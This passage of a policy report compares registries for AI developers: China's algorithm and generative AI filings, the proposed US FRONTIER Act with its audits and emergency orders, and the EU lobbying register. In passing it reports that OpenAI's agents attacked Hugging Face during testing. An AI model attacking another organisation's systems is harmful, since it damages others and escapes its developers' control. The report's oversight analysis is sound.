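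The filing requirement depends on whether a service is offered to the public, regardless of computing power or revenue. A small company therefore needs a filing for a public chatbot, but a developer that uses its model only in-house doesn't, even if that model is the most capable in the country. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a guide for companies, explains that the 2023 measures generally don't cover research or tools for a firm's own staff.

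The 2022 provisions set these deadlines:

| Event | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A service starts | Provider files | 10 working days |
| Filed information changes | Provider updates the filing | 10 working days |
| A service closes | Provider cancels the filing | 20 working days |
| A complete filing arrives | Authority accepts it, issues a number and publishes the entry | 30 working days |

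If the provider and the authority both take the full time allowed, the public entry appears about eight weeks after launch. The provider must then show its filing number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the entry.

### The public entry and the confidential file

A filing contains the provider's name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text the provider proposes to publish. In August 2022, the CAC released the first thirty entries, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance.

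Sheehan and Du (2022) found in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* that most entries were a single page with six short answers and almost no meaningful detail. The social media site Weibo, for example, said that its algorithm for listing popular searches added up how much people searched for, discussed and shared a topic, then multiplied the total by a coefficient for interaction. Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed this.

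The confidential file is more detailed, and Sheehan and Du worked out some of its contents from screenshots in the registry's user manual. Providers must name each open-source or self-built dataset they used for training, give its source, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. They also upload a security self-assessment, but the manual doesn't show what it must contain. Other sections cover the algorithm's strategy and risks. The government doesn't appear to get the algorithms themselves or their code, although some observers had thought it would.

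Officials may not have understood everything they received. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their technology in a meeting with the CAC. Sheehan and Du still think the registry was a reasonable start, because it showed officials where they lacked information and gave them a basis for demanding more.

### Where filing becomes licensing

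As written, the 2023 measures add little for generative AI. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing under the 2022 provisions. Those provisions let a company file after launch and require the authority to accept any filing whose materials are complete, so the company registers the algorithm without needing approval for it.

In practice, the CAC added a second and much harder procedure. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, describes it on the basis of official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. Bit Wise is a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. A company with a public chatbot would typically go through these steps:

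1. It makes the ordinary algorithm filing, which is largely a formality.
2. It submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives the provincial office accounts with which to test the model before launch. Some lawyers said that the CAC hires outside agencies to do the testing.
4. If the testers dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.

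A filing requirement becomes a licensing requirement when officials can reject a filing because of how the model answers, and the company can't launch until they accept one. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always change the model and try again. But a company could have to keep doing this for a long time.

Scholars have disagreed about how strict the system is. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that, according to lawyers, many firms only had to register their security assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety, which made the process more like licensing. Bit Wise's account supports Sheehan on public generative AI products, although the lawyers contradicted each other on some details and said the procedure kept changing.

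Filing may have become faster since then. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports a two-month average, citing a Beijing city government press conference in February. That is still longer than the 30 working days in the 2022 provisions, though the average may include time that companies spend correcting their models.

#### What the tests cover

A national standard that took effect in November 2025 gives companies and testers a common method. It lists 31 types of risk, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and promoting pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The others include infringing copyright, invading privacy and giving unreliable answers in sensitive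 services such as medical advice.

The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 types and updates them at least once a month. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all the listed risks. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and beliefs, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics.

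This is a poor test for catastrophic risk. None of the 31 types covers a model evading its developer's control. A 90% pass rate also makes more sense for offensive remarks than for help with biological weapons, where a single useful answer could enable great harm.

Under the standard, the provider should repeat the safety assessment in-house after an important update. The clause doesn't define "important update" or require the provider to send the results to the CAC. CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and change their models quickly.

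### More than 1,200 services

Providers had filed 1,245 generative AI services by October 31, 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Cui (2025) gives the total as 64 in December 2023 and 302 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports a total of 748 by the end of 2025.

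Foreign companies file too. Yesky's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* lists Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI among seven services for phones that the CAC announced in July.

ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) notes that the total of 1,245 filed services is not the number of models or companies. It probably isn't the number of services in operation either. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) put the total at 1,112 at the end of August, and 133 new filings over the next two months brought it to exactly 1,245. Likewise, 48 new filings in January and February took the total from 748 to 796, the figure in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Either no filed service closed in those four months, or the CAC keeps closed services in its total.

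The CAC doesn't publish unsuccessful filings, so outsiders can't calculate how often it rejects them. Bit Wise cites an estimate by the news site 36kr that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed a filing by May 2024. But academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to release them.

#### Apps built on filed models

Companies had also registered 955 applications or functions that directly use a filed model. Local offices handle these through a separate procedure. Each app must display the name of the model it uses and that model's filing number, or its own registration number.

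This resembles the customer check that McKernon and colleagues proposed. An app maker that chooses a filed model can use the separate procedure for apps. One that runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and offers it to the public generally needs a full filing, according to Mondaq's guide. China therefore makes the business that offers such a model to the public responsible for filing it, which answers, at least for public services, the question Hadfield left open about businesses that download open-weight models.

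The rules are less clear when an app maker alters a filed model. Writing new prompts or connecting the model to documents doesn't normally require a new filing. Substantial retraining can, but Mondaq's guide notes that the public rules give no numerical threshold. The guide advises companies to consider whether they have changed the model's weights, materially changed its abilities or taken independent control of it. The EU's one-third rule is easier to apply because it sets a numerical threshold.

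### Complaints and sanctions

Under the 2022 provisions, any person or organisation can complain about a violation, including a missing or false filing. The authorities must handle complaints promptly, but the provisions don't set a deadline or specify what evidence a complainant needs.

Because companies must display a filing number, users can easily spot and report a chatbot that lacks one, even if they know nothing about how the company trained it. But they would have little chance of noticing that a company had left a dataset out of its confidential file.

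The authorities first warn or publicly criticize a provider that fails to file, update its entry or show its filing number, and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they suspend its information updates and fine it. The fine is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), and New York's daily fine would reach that maximum in two weeks.

If a provider obtained its filing by hiding relevant facts or submitting false material, the authorities must cancel the filing and issue a warning or public criticism. In serious cases they also impose the suspension and fine. They must also cancel a filing if the provider shuts down its service without reporting it, or if serious violations have led officials to close its website or revoke its business licence.

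Cancellation could hurt a chatbot company much more than the fine. Regulators treat an accepted filing as a condition for launching a public chatbot, so a company that lost its filing would probably have to take the service offline. No cancellation for false material appears to be public, so it is hard to tell whether the CAC uses this power or how often it checks filings for accuracy.

Action against services that never filed is better documented. In April 2026, the CAC began a national campaign whose first targets included failure to file or register. Mondaq's guide reports that officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products in the first phase. That total covers all kinds of violations, and the guide doesn't give a separate figure for missing filings.

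Officials also use large platforms to find and remove products. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that Shanghai's internet regulator directed 15 platforms, including the shopping site Pinduoduo and the video site Bilibili, to remove unfiled AI products and other prohibited material. By June 2025, platforms under its direction had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents for various violations. By working through platforms, a regulator can keep an unfiled product from many of its users without fining the company that made it.

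### What other registries could copy

China's ten-day deadline for updates is stricter than New York's rule, which sets no number of days. But the CAC announced only one changed filing for September and October 2026, when more than 1,100 services were already on file. Companies almost certainly altered far more than one model in that time.

Some providers may be ignoring the duty, or the CAC may announce only certain changes. The wording of the rule may also explain much of the gap, because a provider has to report changes to the filed information rather than to the model itself. A company could retrain a chatbot to be much better at writing code while its name, field of use and type of algorithm stayed the same. Some of these changes should show up in the confidential list of datasets, if the company keeps it up to date. A regulator therefore needs both a short deadline and a form that covers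 whatever it wants to track, such as a model's abilities or the tools it can use.

The pre-launch tests would be harder to copy. Convergence Analysis describes the registry as primarily a tool for aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social aims. Officials with that purpose can judge a chatbot largely by reading its answers. An agency concerned with cyberattacks or loss of control would have to measure abilities that have no agreed tests, and it would need access to models that companies use only in-house.

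The CAC can also delay a launch without publishing its reasons, and the 2022 provisions contain no appeal procedure of their own. A country that copied this arrangement would give its officials a way to censor AI models, even if it had set up the registry for safety. Requiring services to display a filing number carries much less of that risk, and a registry could impose this requirement without having the power to approve models.

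## United States federal reporting rules and the FRONTIER Act

US federal officials began collecting reports from frontier developers before any state did, under an executive order that lasted less than 15 months. Congress has not passed a law to replace it. One proposed replacement, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would create a national registry very similar to New York's but with much stronger checks.

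### The 2023 order and its end

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing or planning to develop powerful general-purpose models. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report their clusters' location and computing power.

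The legal basis for the reporting duty was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry for national defence and lets officials survey companies to find out what they can produce. Critics argued that a power to survey the defence industry didn't cover continuous supervision of commercial software. No court settled the question before the duty ended.

The department began with individual surveys, and in September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule. Every quarter, a company would tell the department whether it had carried out a training run above the threshold or planned one in the next six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Officials would therefore have learned about some models before they were trained, whereas New York's form collects no information about models.

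The department never finished the rule. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty.

An executive order can take effect faster than a statute. The White House announced that developers were reporting within three months of Biden's signature, while the FRONTIER Act would give them a year to register. But a new president can cancel an order without a vote or a replacement, and companies that expect this have little reason to invest in complying. Opponents of a statute must win a vote in both chambers to repeal it, although an unwilling administration can still neglect to enforce it.

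Trump's own arrangements are just as easy to undo. The accord he signed with AI executives in September 2026 is voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### Who would register, and what they would file

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act on July 23, 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would sort developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system.

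| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Registration, safety framework, yearly audit, quarterly summaries of internal-use risk |
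| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The spending test would cover some companies that the state laws treat as small. A start-up that had earned $60 million and spent $3 billion on AI over three years would have to register, but one with no product would not, however much it spent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the bill as the first federal registry of frontier developers and mentions SSI (Safe Superintelligence), a company worth $32 billion whose website has about 320 words. SSI would have to register only if it had earned more than $50 million in three years.

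The tiers have two other weak points. First, the bill defines an affiliate as a company connected to another "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a subsidiary that the parent controls directly. This is presumably a drafting error, but a developer could use it to split its spending between parent and subsidiary. Second, the Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but not lower them, even as training becomes more efficient.

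The bill's registration form is nearly the same as New York's and also has no entry for models. New York's office can ask registrants for more information, but the bill's registration clause does not expressly give the Under Secretary that power. Like New York's law, the bill leaves it unclear whether the public list of registrants would show their owners.

The update duty is stricter than New York's. A developer must renew its statement every year, and also no later than the day it transfers a frontier model or the reported information materially changes. Suppose again that a fund buys 6% of Ostrel, the imaginary developer, on March 3. Ostrel would have to file that day. If it waited 90 days, the fine would be $900,000, ten times the maximum in New York.

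Ostrel might owe far more, because a separate, general clause sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for any violation of the section that contains the registration duty. Ninety days could then cost up to $90 million, though a court might well decide that the specific fine replaces the general one. The general clause also allows the Attorney General to seek an injunction, so a judge could order an unregistered developer to stop work. The Under Secretary can't impose either penalty, so somebody has to sue, which makes action over a short delay unlikely.

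The other filings follow the state laws closely, with some changes that matter:

- The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer couldn't satisfy the law by promising almost nothing.
- A developer that redacts a published document would have to send the Under Secretary the full text. Under the state laws it only has to keep a copy.
- Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model would count as critical safety incidents even if nobody was hurt. Developers would have 72 hours to report them.
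- The ban on false statements is narrower than California's. It applies only to transparency reports, and only if the developer knew that the statement was inaccurate.

### Licensed verification organisations

Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation* (IVO) to judge whether the framework is good enough. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Ostrel, with $6 billion in revenue over three years, would need an IVO if it had also spent $10 billion on AI.

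The process would work like this:

1. An organisation applies to the Under Secretary for a licence. It must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and methods it will use.
2. The developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models used only in-house.
3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same moment, so the developer can't delay bad news.
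4. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems. The IVO then has seven days to judge whether the fixes are adequate, and the developer reports to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original assessment.
5. If the IVO later concludes that new information or abilities have made a favourable finding invalid, it must send a supplemental report within seven days.

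The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, such as after an incident. This is the closest thing to monitoring in any American law or bill covered so far, and it handles lag much better than the registry. Ostrel's registry entry could stay accurate while its newest model became able to break into computer networks. An IVO with access to the company's systems might notice within weeks and would then have to tell the government.

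As with the Illinois audit, the developer chooses who checks it. The main safeguard is that the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Injured people could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

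The largest developers' duty to hire an IVO also depends on the administration's support. It begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with capacity to take on a client. If the Under Secretary never licensed one, these developers would never have to hire an IVO, though they would still need the yearly audit.

Smaller frontier developers would need neither kind of check. Nat Purser works for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports audits for all frontier developers. She warns in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

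In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also objects that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations. Members of the public could report critical safety incidents confidentially, but an employee who knew that Ostrel had misled its IVO might have no incident to report.

### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on a particular model, including its internal use, if the model posed an *imminent catastrophic risk*. An IVO that found such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. Officials could not, however, remove a developer from the registry.

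The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger were too imminent. The developer could request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Courts could review a final order, but they could review a provisional order only on constitutional claims.

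Orders would normally also cover modified versions of the model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. Otherwise Ostrel could make a small change to a suspended model and release it under another name. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

An emergency order is a far more serious threat than removal from a list, but it addresses a different problem. Ostrel could receive one even if its paperwork were perfect, and it could lie about its owners for years without risking one.

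The section would also bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the Trump administration has already built a licensing regime in practice through separate steps, although the administration's June 2026 order disclaimed one. The bill would make such steps unenforceable if they rested substantially on that kind of risk, but it would not rule out restrictions on other grounds.

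### What would happen to the state laws

Section 9 of the bill, as introduced, would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the section's targets.

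All three states' requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports would almost certainly end, as would Illinois's audit requirement. California's protection for safety staff who report violations might survive, since it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three areas.

It is less clear whether the New York and Illinois registries would survive. Section 9 mentions registration only in its definition of outside auditing, and only for requirements related to reducing catastrophic risk. A state could argue that a list of names, addresses and shareholders falls outside that definition. It could also argue that "new" obligations don't include those already in force, although the summary suggests otherwise. If New York won only the first argument, it would keep its registry, but the registered companies would have almost no other obligations to the state.

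Section 9 has no starting date of its own, so it would bind the states as soon as the bill became law, a year before the federal requirements for registration, frameworks and audits began. During that year, a developer that California now requires to follow its published framework could have no legal duty to have a framework.

### The bill after the November elections

The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, wanted a committee session in September to amend it (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he also wanted new language on containing AI systems. No committee vote appears to have followed, and the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

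Democrats then won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trump can still veto a bill, and if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 senators from outside their majority to override him. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees opportunities for bipartisan bills but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

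Trahan has been rewriting the bill. On November 19 she published a summary of a version with "floor" pre-emption, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Obernolte had not joined the new version by December 4, though Hashim and colleagues report that the two were still talking.

A floor would be hard to apply to registries because someone would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or individual clauses. New York's two-year renewal is weaker than the yearly renewal in the original bill, but its power to demand extra information is stronger. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide.

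#### Disclosing how AI builds AI

According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, the rewrite would also require disclosures and audits concerning *recursive self-improvement*. The term means using AI to develop its own successors while people do little of the work. ARI had proposed something similar in October. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that ARI's framework would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, giving the federal government a closer look at this work.

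The original bill only indirectly covers how much of a company's research AI systems do. Ostrel's quarterly summary would describe the catastrophic risks of its internal models, but Ostrel could conclude that the risks were low and never mention that AI systems now did half of its research. That share could be the best early warning that the company's next model will arrive sooner than officials expect.

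#### Other bills with a duty to notify

The AI Kill Switch Act, by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill might not have covered that attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to third parties.

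A bill by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go beyond notification by requiring developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Marsha Blackburn has drafted a filing requirement for foreign developers. The FRONTIER Act has no separate rule for them, but its definitions would cover a foreign company that offered a frontier model in the United States.

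### One registry or several

Supporters of a single federal system want to spare developers from differing state rules. At a panel on December 1, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) said that states could define AI products differently and that conflicting requirements burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

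These arguments for uniform rules are weak for registries. New York and Illinois use the same definitions and nearly the same form, so filing a third copy would be little extra work for a large developer, and no small business trains a model above 10^26 operations. The arguments are stronger for audits and incident reporting, because duplicate audits and conflicting deadlines would be a bigger burden.

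A federal registry would have advantages over state ones. It would cover developers that avoided New York and Illinois, and its officials would work in the department that could halt a dangerous model. Those officials would also receive the unredacted documents and IVO reports, which a state office is less likely to have the staff to interpret.

Opponents of pre-emption worry about losing the ability to respond quickly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", criticising a three-year limit on state laws in the June draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew. The July bill has no expiry date, so his objection applies to it more strongly. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections instead of broadly removing them.

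The states can also argue from the history of Biden's order. When Trump revoked it, no other American registry or reporting law for frontier developers was in force. A president who disliked the FRONTIER Act couldn't repeal it alone, but could appoint an Under Secretary who licensed no IVOs and rarely examined a filing. The bill partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and bring their own suits against developers, but they couldn't license an IVO or order an assessment. New York's registry would keep operating under a hostile president, which is a good reason to keep it even if Congress creates a better one.

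## The EU lobbying registry: self-registration, complaints and removal

The American registries of AI developers are too new to show how well self-registration works. The EU Transparency Register, a public list of organisations that lobby the European Union's institutions, has relied on it since 2011. Anyone can complain about a registrant, and the main penalty is removal from the register. The register had more than 12,400 registrants in 2024, according to *The Transparency Register*, a blog post by the European consumer organisation BEUC.

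The European Parliament and the Commission set up the register, and the Council, which represents national governments, joined them under the European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021). The three institutions refuse certain kinds of access to anyone who hasn't registered, a principle they call *conditionality*. The agreement can't impose fines on lobbyists because it isn't legislation.

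### What lobbyists file

The agreement covers almost anyone who tries to influence EU policy, from multinational companies to self-employed consultants. It exempts national governments, political parties and citizens acting for themselves. Answering an official's specific request for facts doesn't count as lobbying.

Registrants list their contacts, the EU laws they want to influence, the staff time they spend on lobbying, their affiliations and any EU grants. The financial information depends on whose interests they represent:

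- Companies and trade associations estimate their yearly lobbying costs and choose a bracket, such as €1 million to €1.25 million. The highest bracket is €10 million or more.
- Consultancies and law firms give a bracket for what each client paid them for lobbying.
- Organisations without commercial interests give their total budget and main sources of funding.

Every registrant accepts a code of conduct. Under the code, lobbyists must identify themselves and whoever they work for, and must not obtain information dishonestly or put undue pressure on officials. They must also keep their entry complete, accurate and up to date, so a false entry breaches the code.

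Until 2021, an entry appeared on the website as soon as a lobbyist submitted it. The register's Secretariat, whose staff come from all three institutions, now first checks that the applicant exists, does relevant work, isn't exempt and has accepted the code. It can reject an application, but it doesn't judge whether an honest applicant deserves to lobby, as a licensing authority might.

Registrants must update their entries every year. They get an automatic email reminder when an update is due, and those that ignore it face suspension and then removal.

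### What registration gives access to

Removal from the register hurts a lobbyist only as much as losing access does. *Transparency in European Public Affairs* (Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel, 2025), a presentation by members of the Secretariat, sets out what each institution reserved for registered lobbyists by November 2025.

| Institution | Reserved for registered lobbyists | What others can still do |
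|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Access passes; speaking at or co-hosting events on its premises; joining members' informal groups; meeting managers | Meet members of Parliament, whose rules only recommend that they meet registered lobbyists |
| Commission | Meeting commissioners, their advisers and all managers; certain seats in expert groups | Meet other staff |
| Council | Meeting the secretary-general and directors-general; thematic briefings; speaking at public events | Meet other staff, who should consult their managers first |

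Parliament alone issues 6,000 to 7,000 passes a year. It began requiring registration for events only in 2023, after the "Qatargate" scandal, in which Qatar allegedly bought influence with members of Parliament. One of the organisations involved was not on the register when it co-hosted a conference with Parliament in June 2022, and no rule at the time required it to be.

These rules resemble the customer check that McKernon and colleagues proposed for AI models, except that officials, rather than customers, do the checking. An official must look up a lobbyist before agreeing to a meeting, but one who wants the meeting may skip this step. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Transparency Register provides useful but limited information on lobbying activities* (2024) found few internal controls to show whether officials look. The rules also don't cover spontaneous meetings, unscheduled phone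 calls or emails.

### How a complaint works

Suppose that Ostrel, the imaginary AI developer, has registered as a lobbyist and secretly controls an association of AI users. The association has also registered and lobbies for the same changes to the law. A watchdog group finds out.

1. The group complains to the Secretariat in writing. Any person or organisation may do this within one year of the alleged breach, but not anonymously.
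2. The group attaches evidence showing a "reasonable probability" that Ostrel broke the code. It doesn't have to prove its case.
3. If the complaint is admissible, the Secretariat must investigate. It sends Ostrel a copy, with all the attachments, and gives it 20 working days to respond. It can suspend Ostrel's entry in the meantime.
4. If the complaint is mainly about inaccurate information and Ostrel corrects its entry within those 20 days, the Secretariat closes the case and Ostrel stays on the register.
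5. Otherwise, the Secretariat writes a report. If it finds a breach, it can give Ostrel another 20 working days to put things right, issue a formal warning, or do both.
6. If Ostrel still doesn't comply, or a warning isn't enough, the Secretariat removes it. For a serious breach, it can also ban Ostrel from registering again for between 20 working days and two years, and publish the decision.
7. Ostrel can ask the secretaries-general of the three institutions to review these extra measures, which normally stay in force during the review. If it loses, it can go to the EU's Court of Justice or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration.

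The complainant needs more evidence than a member of the public who reports an AI incident in New York, but the Secretariat must investigate an admissible complaint and explain its decision. It must also give reasons if it finds a complaint inadmissible. New York's office doesn't have to reply to a report.

The complaints procedure suits watchdogs better than employees. An Ostrel employee who knew about the association would have to give their name to complain, and Ostrel would receive the complaint.

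The fourth step is the weakest because Ostrel could hide its association for years, admit it within 20 working days of being caught, and face no penalty. A company that expects this has little reason to disclose such an association voluntarily.

#### A case that reached the Ombudsman

In one case, an organisation filed complaints against two registrants, alleging that they had failed to declare their relationship with each other and the associated links to other organisations and people. The European Ombudsman records that the Secretariat found both complaints admissible and opened investigations.

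The Ombudsman later suggested that the Secretariat investigate more thoroughly, ask registrants for more information, and check doubtful claims against independent or public sources. She also wanted clearer guidance on which "affiliates" a registrant must declare.

In its reply, *Note on the concrete actions taken by the Secretariat*, the Secretariat of the Transparency Register maintains that it already investigates thoroughly. It asks registrants for documents such as articles of association and compares them with public records, including Belgium's official gazette and company database. It accepted the point about affiliates and rewrote its guidelines and registration form.

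Those methods work reasonably well for checking links between organisations, because many countries publish company records. They would be much less useful for checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model, because no public database contains that information.

### Who gets removed

Between 2019 and 2022, the Secretariat removed an average of 990 registrants a year, or about 3,960 in total. Nearly all had failed a quality check or missed an update. The European Court of Auditors counted only six removals that followed a complaint and an investigation, and just one of those six lobbyists was banned from registering again.

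The audit's percentages suggest that failed checks account for a large share of the other removals, though it doesn't give separate counts for failed checks and missed updates. The Secretariat checked about 34% of registrants each year and, from 2019 to 2021, removed 24% of those it checked because they were ineligible or hadn't corrected their data when asked. In 2022, after the Secretariat began screening applicants, the removal rate fell to 14%.

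Six removals in four years is weak evidence that lobbyists behave well, because registrants can correct inaccurate entries, which would keep the number low even if many complaints were justified. A registrant removed for outdated data can reapply immediately, since only misconduct can lead to a ban. The auditors found that the public website omitted the history of organisations that had re-registered, so readers couldn't easily tell that these organisations had been on the register before.

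Registrants seem to do better at routine upkeep. When the 2021 agreement introduced a new form, existing registrants had until April 30, 2022 to complete it, and 87% did so on time. Automatic reminders and the threat of removal probably helped, though roughly 1,700 registrants missed the deadline.

The number of checks varies a good deal from year to year:

| Year | New applications checked | Existing entries checked |
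|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3,536 | 4,441 |
| 2025, to mid-November | Over 6,000 | Over 1,800 |

Navarro and colleagues give these figures but don't explain the change. Processing more applications may have left the staff less time for existing entries. The Secretariat amounted to about ten full-time posts in 2022, or about one for every 1,200 registrants. BEUC argues that the EU will have to pay for more staff if it wants a reliable register.

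### What the auditors tested

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU institutions' spending and programmes, examined whether the register was a useful source of information about lobbying. It focused on 2019 to 2022 and compared the rules with ten principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

The auditors compared all 12,653 entries on the register in October 2022 with the Commission's payment records. They also examined 100 entries with apparent problems, such as blank compulsory fields or lobbying costs that didn't match the number of staff. Because they chose these 100 entries for their apparent problems, the results from them can't be used to estimate how common errors are across the register.

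They concluded that the register was useful but had duplicate entries, missing compulsory information, and incomplete or inconsistent financial data. The Secretariat's computer system could flag suspicious entries, but staff didn't systematically use this feature when choosing what to check. The Secretariat also kept poor records of its checks.

Registrants choose their own category, which determines what they must disclose about their finances. Of 3,529 organisations that described themselves as NGOs, platforms, networks or similar, 1,207 said they represented only their own or their members' interests, so they didn't have to disclose who funded them. Some may have chosen correctly, but the auditors found no evidence of systematic checks on this choice for organisations that registered before 2021.

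Frontier developers that decide for themselves whether a law covers them would face a similar temptation.

The auditors also compared the register with national registers based on legislation. Germany can fine a lobbyist up to €50,000 for deliberately failing to register or filing false information, and Austria up to €60,000 for breaking its lobbying law. Ireland and Canada can imprison offenders.

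#### How the institutions responded

The auditors recommended that the institutions strengthen and harmonise the rules, publish information on unscheduled meetings with lobbyists, improve data checks and make the website more useful, according to The Brussels Times' *Auditors slam EU’s untransparent transparency register*. One of the auditors, Petrovič, told the newspaper that the existing rules were imprecise and reflected only what the three institutions could agree on.

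The institutions have since acted on some of the audit's criticisms. During the audit, the Commission applied its rule on meetings only to commissioners, their advisers and the most senior officials, and Parliament had no such rule for its staff. Both now apply such a rule to all their managers. The Secretariat also had no rules of procedure at the time, but the EU Transparency Register's *Documents* page shows that it published some in August 2026.

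Wider reform has been slower. The 2021 agreement, which remains in force, called for a review by July 2025. In November 2025, the EU Transparency Register published papers from a high-level working group, including a list of measures to consider "in the event of a review".

### How old the spending figures are

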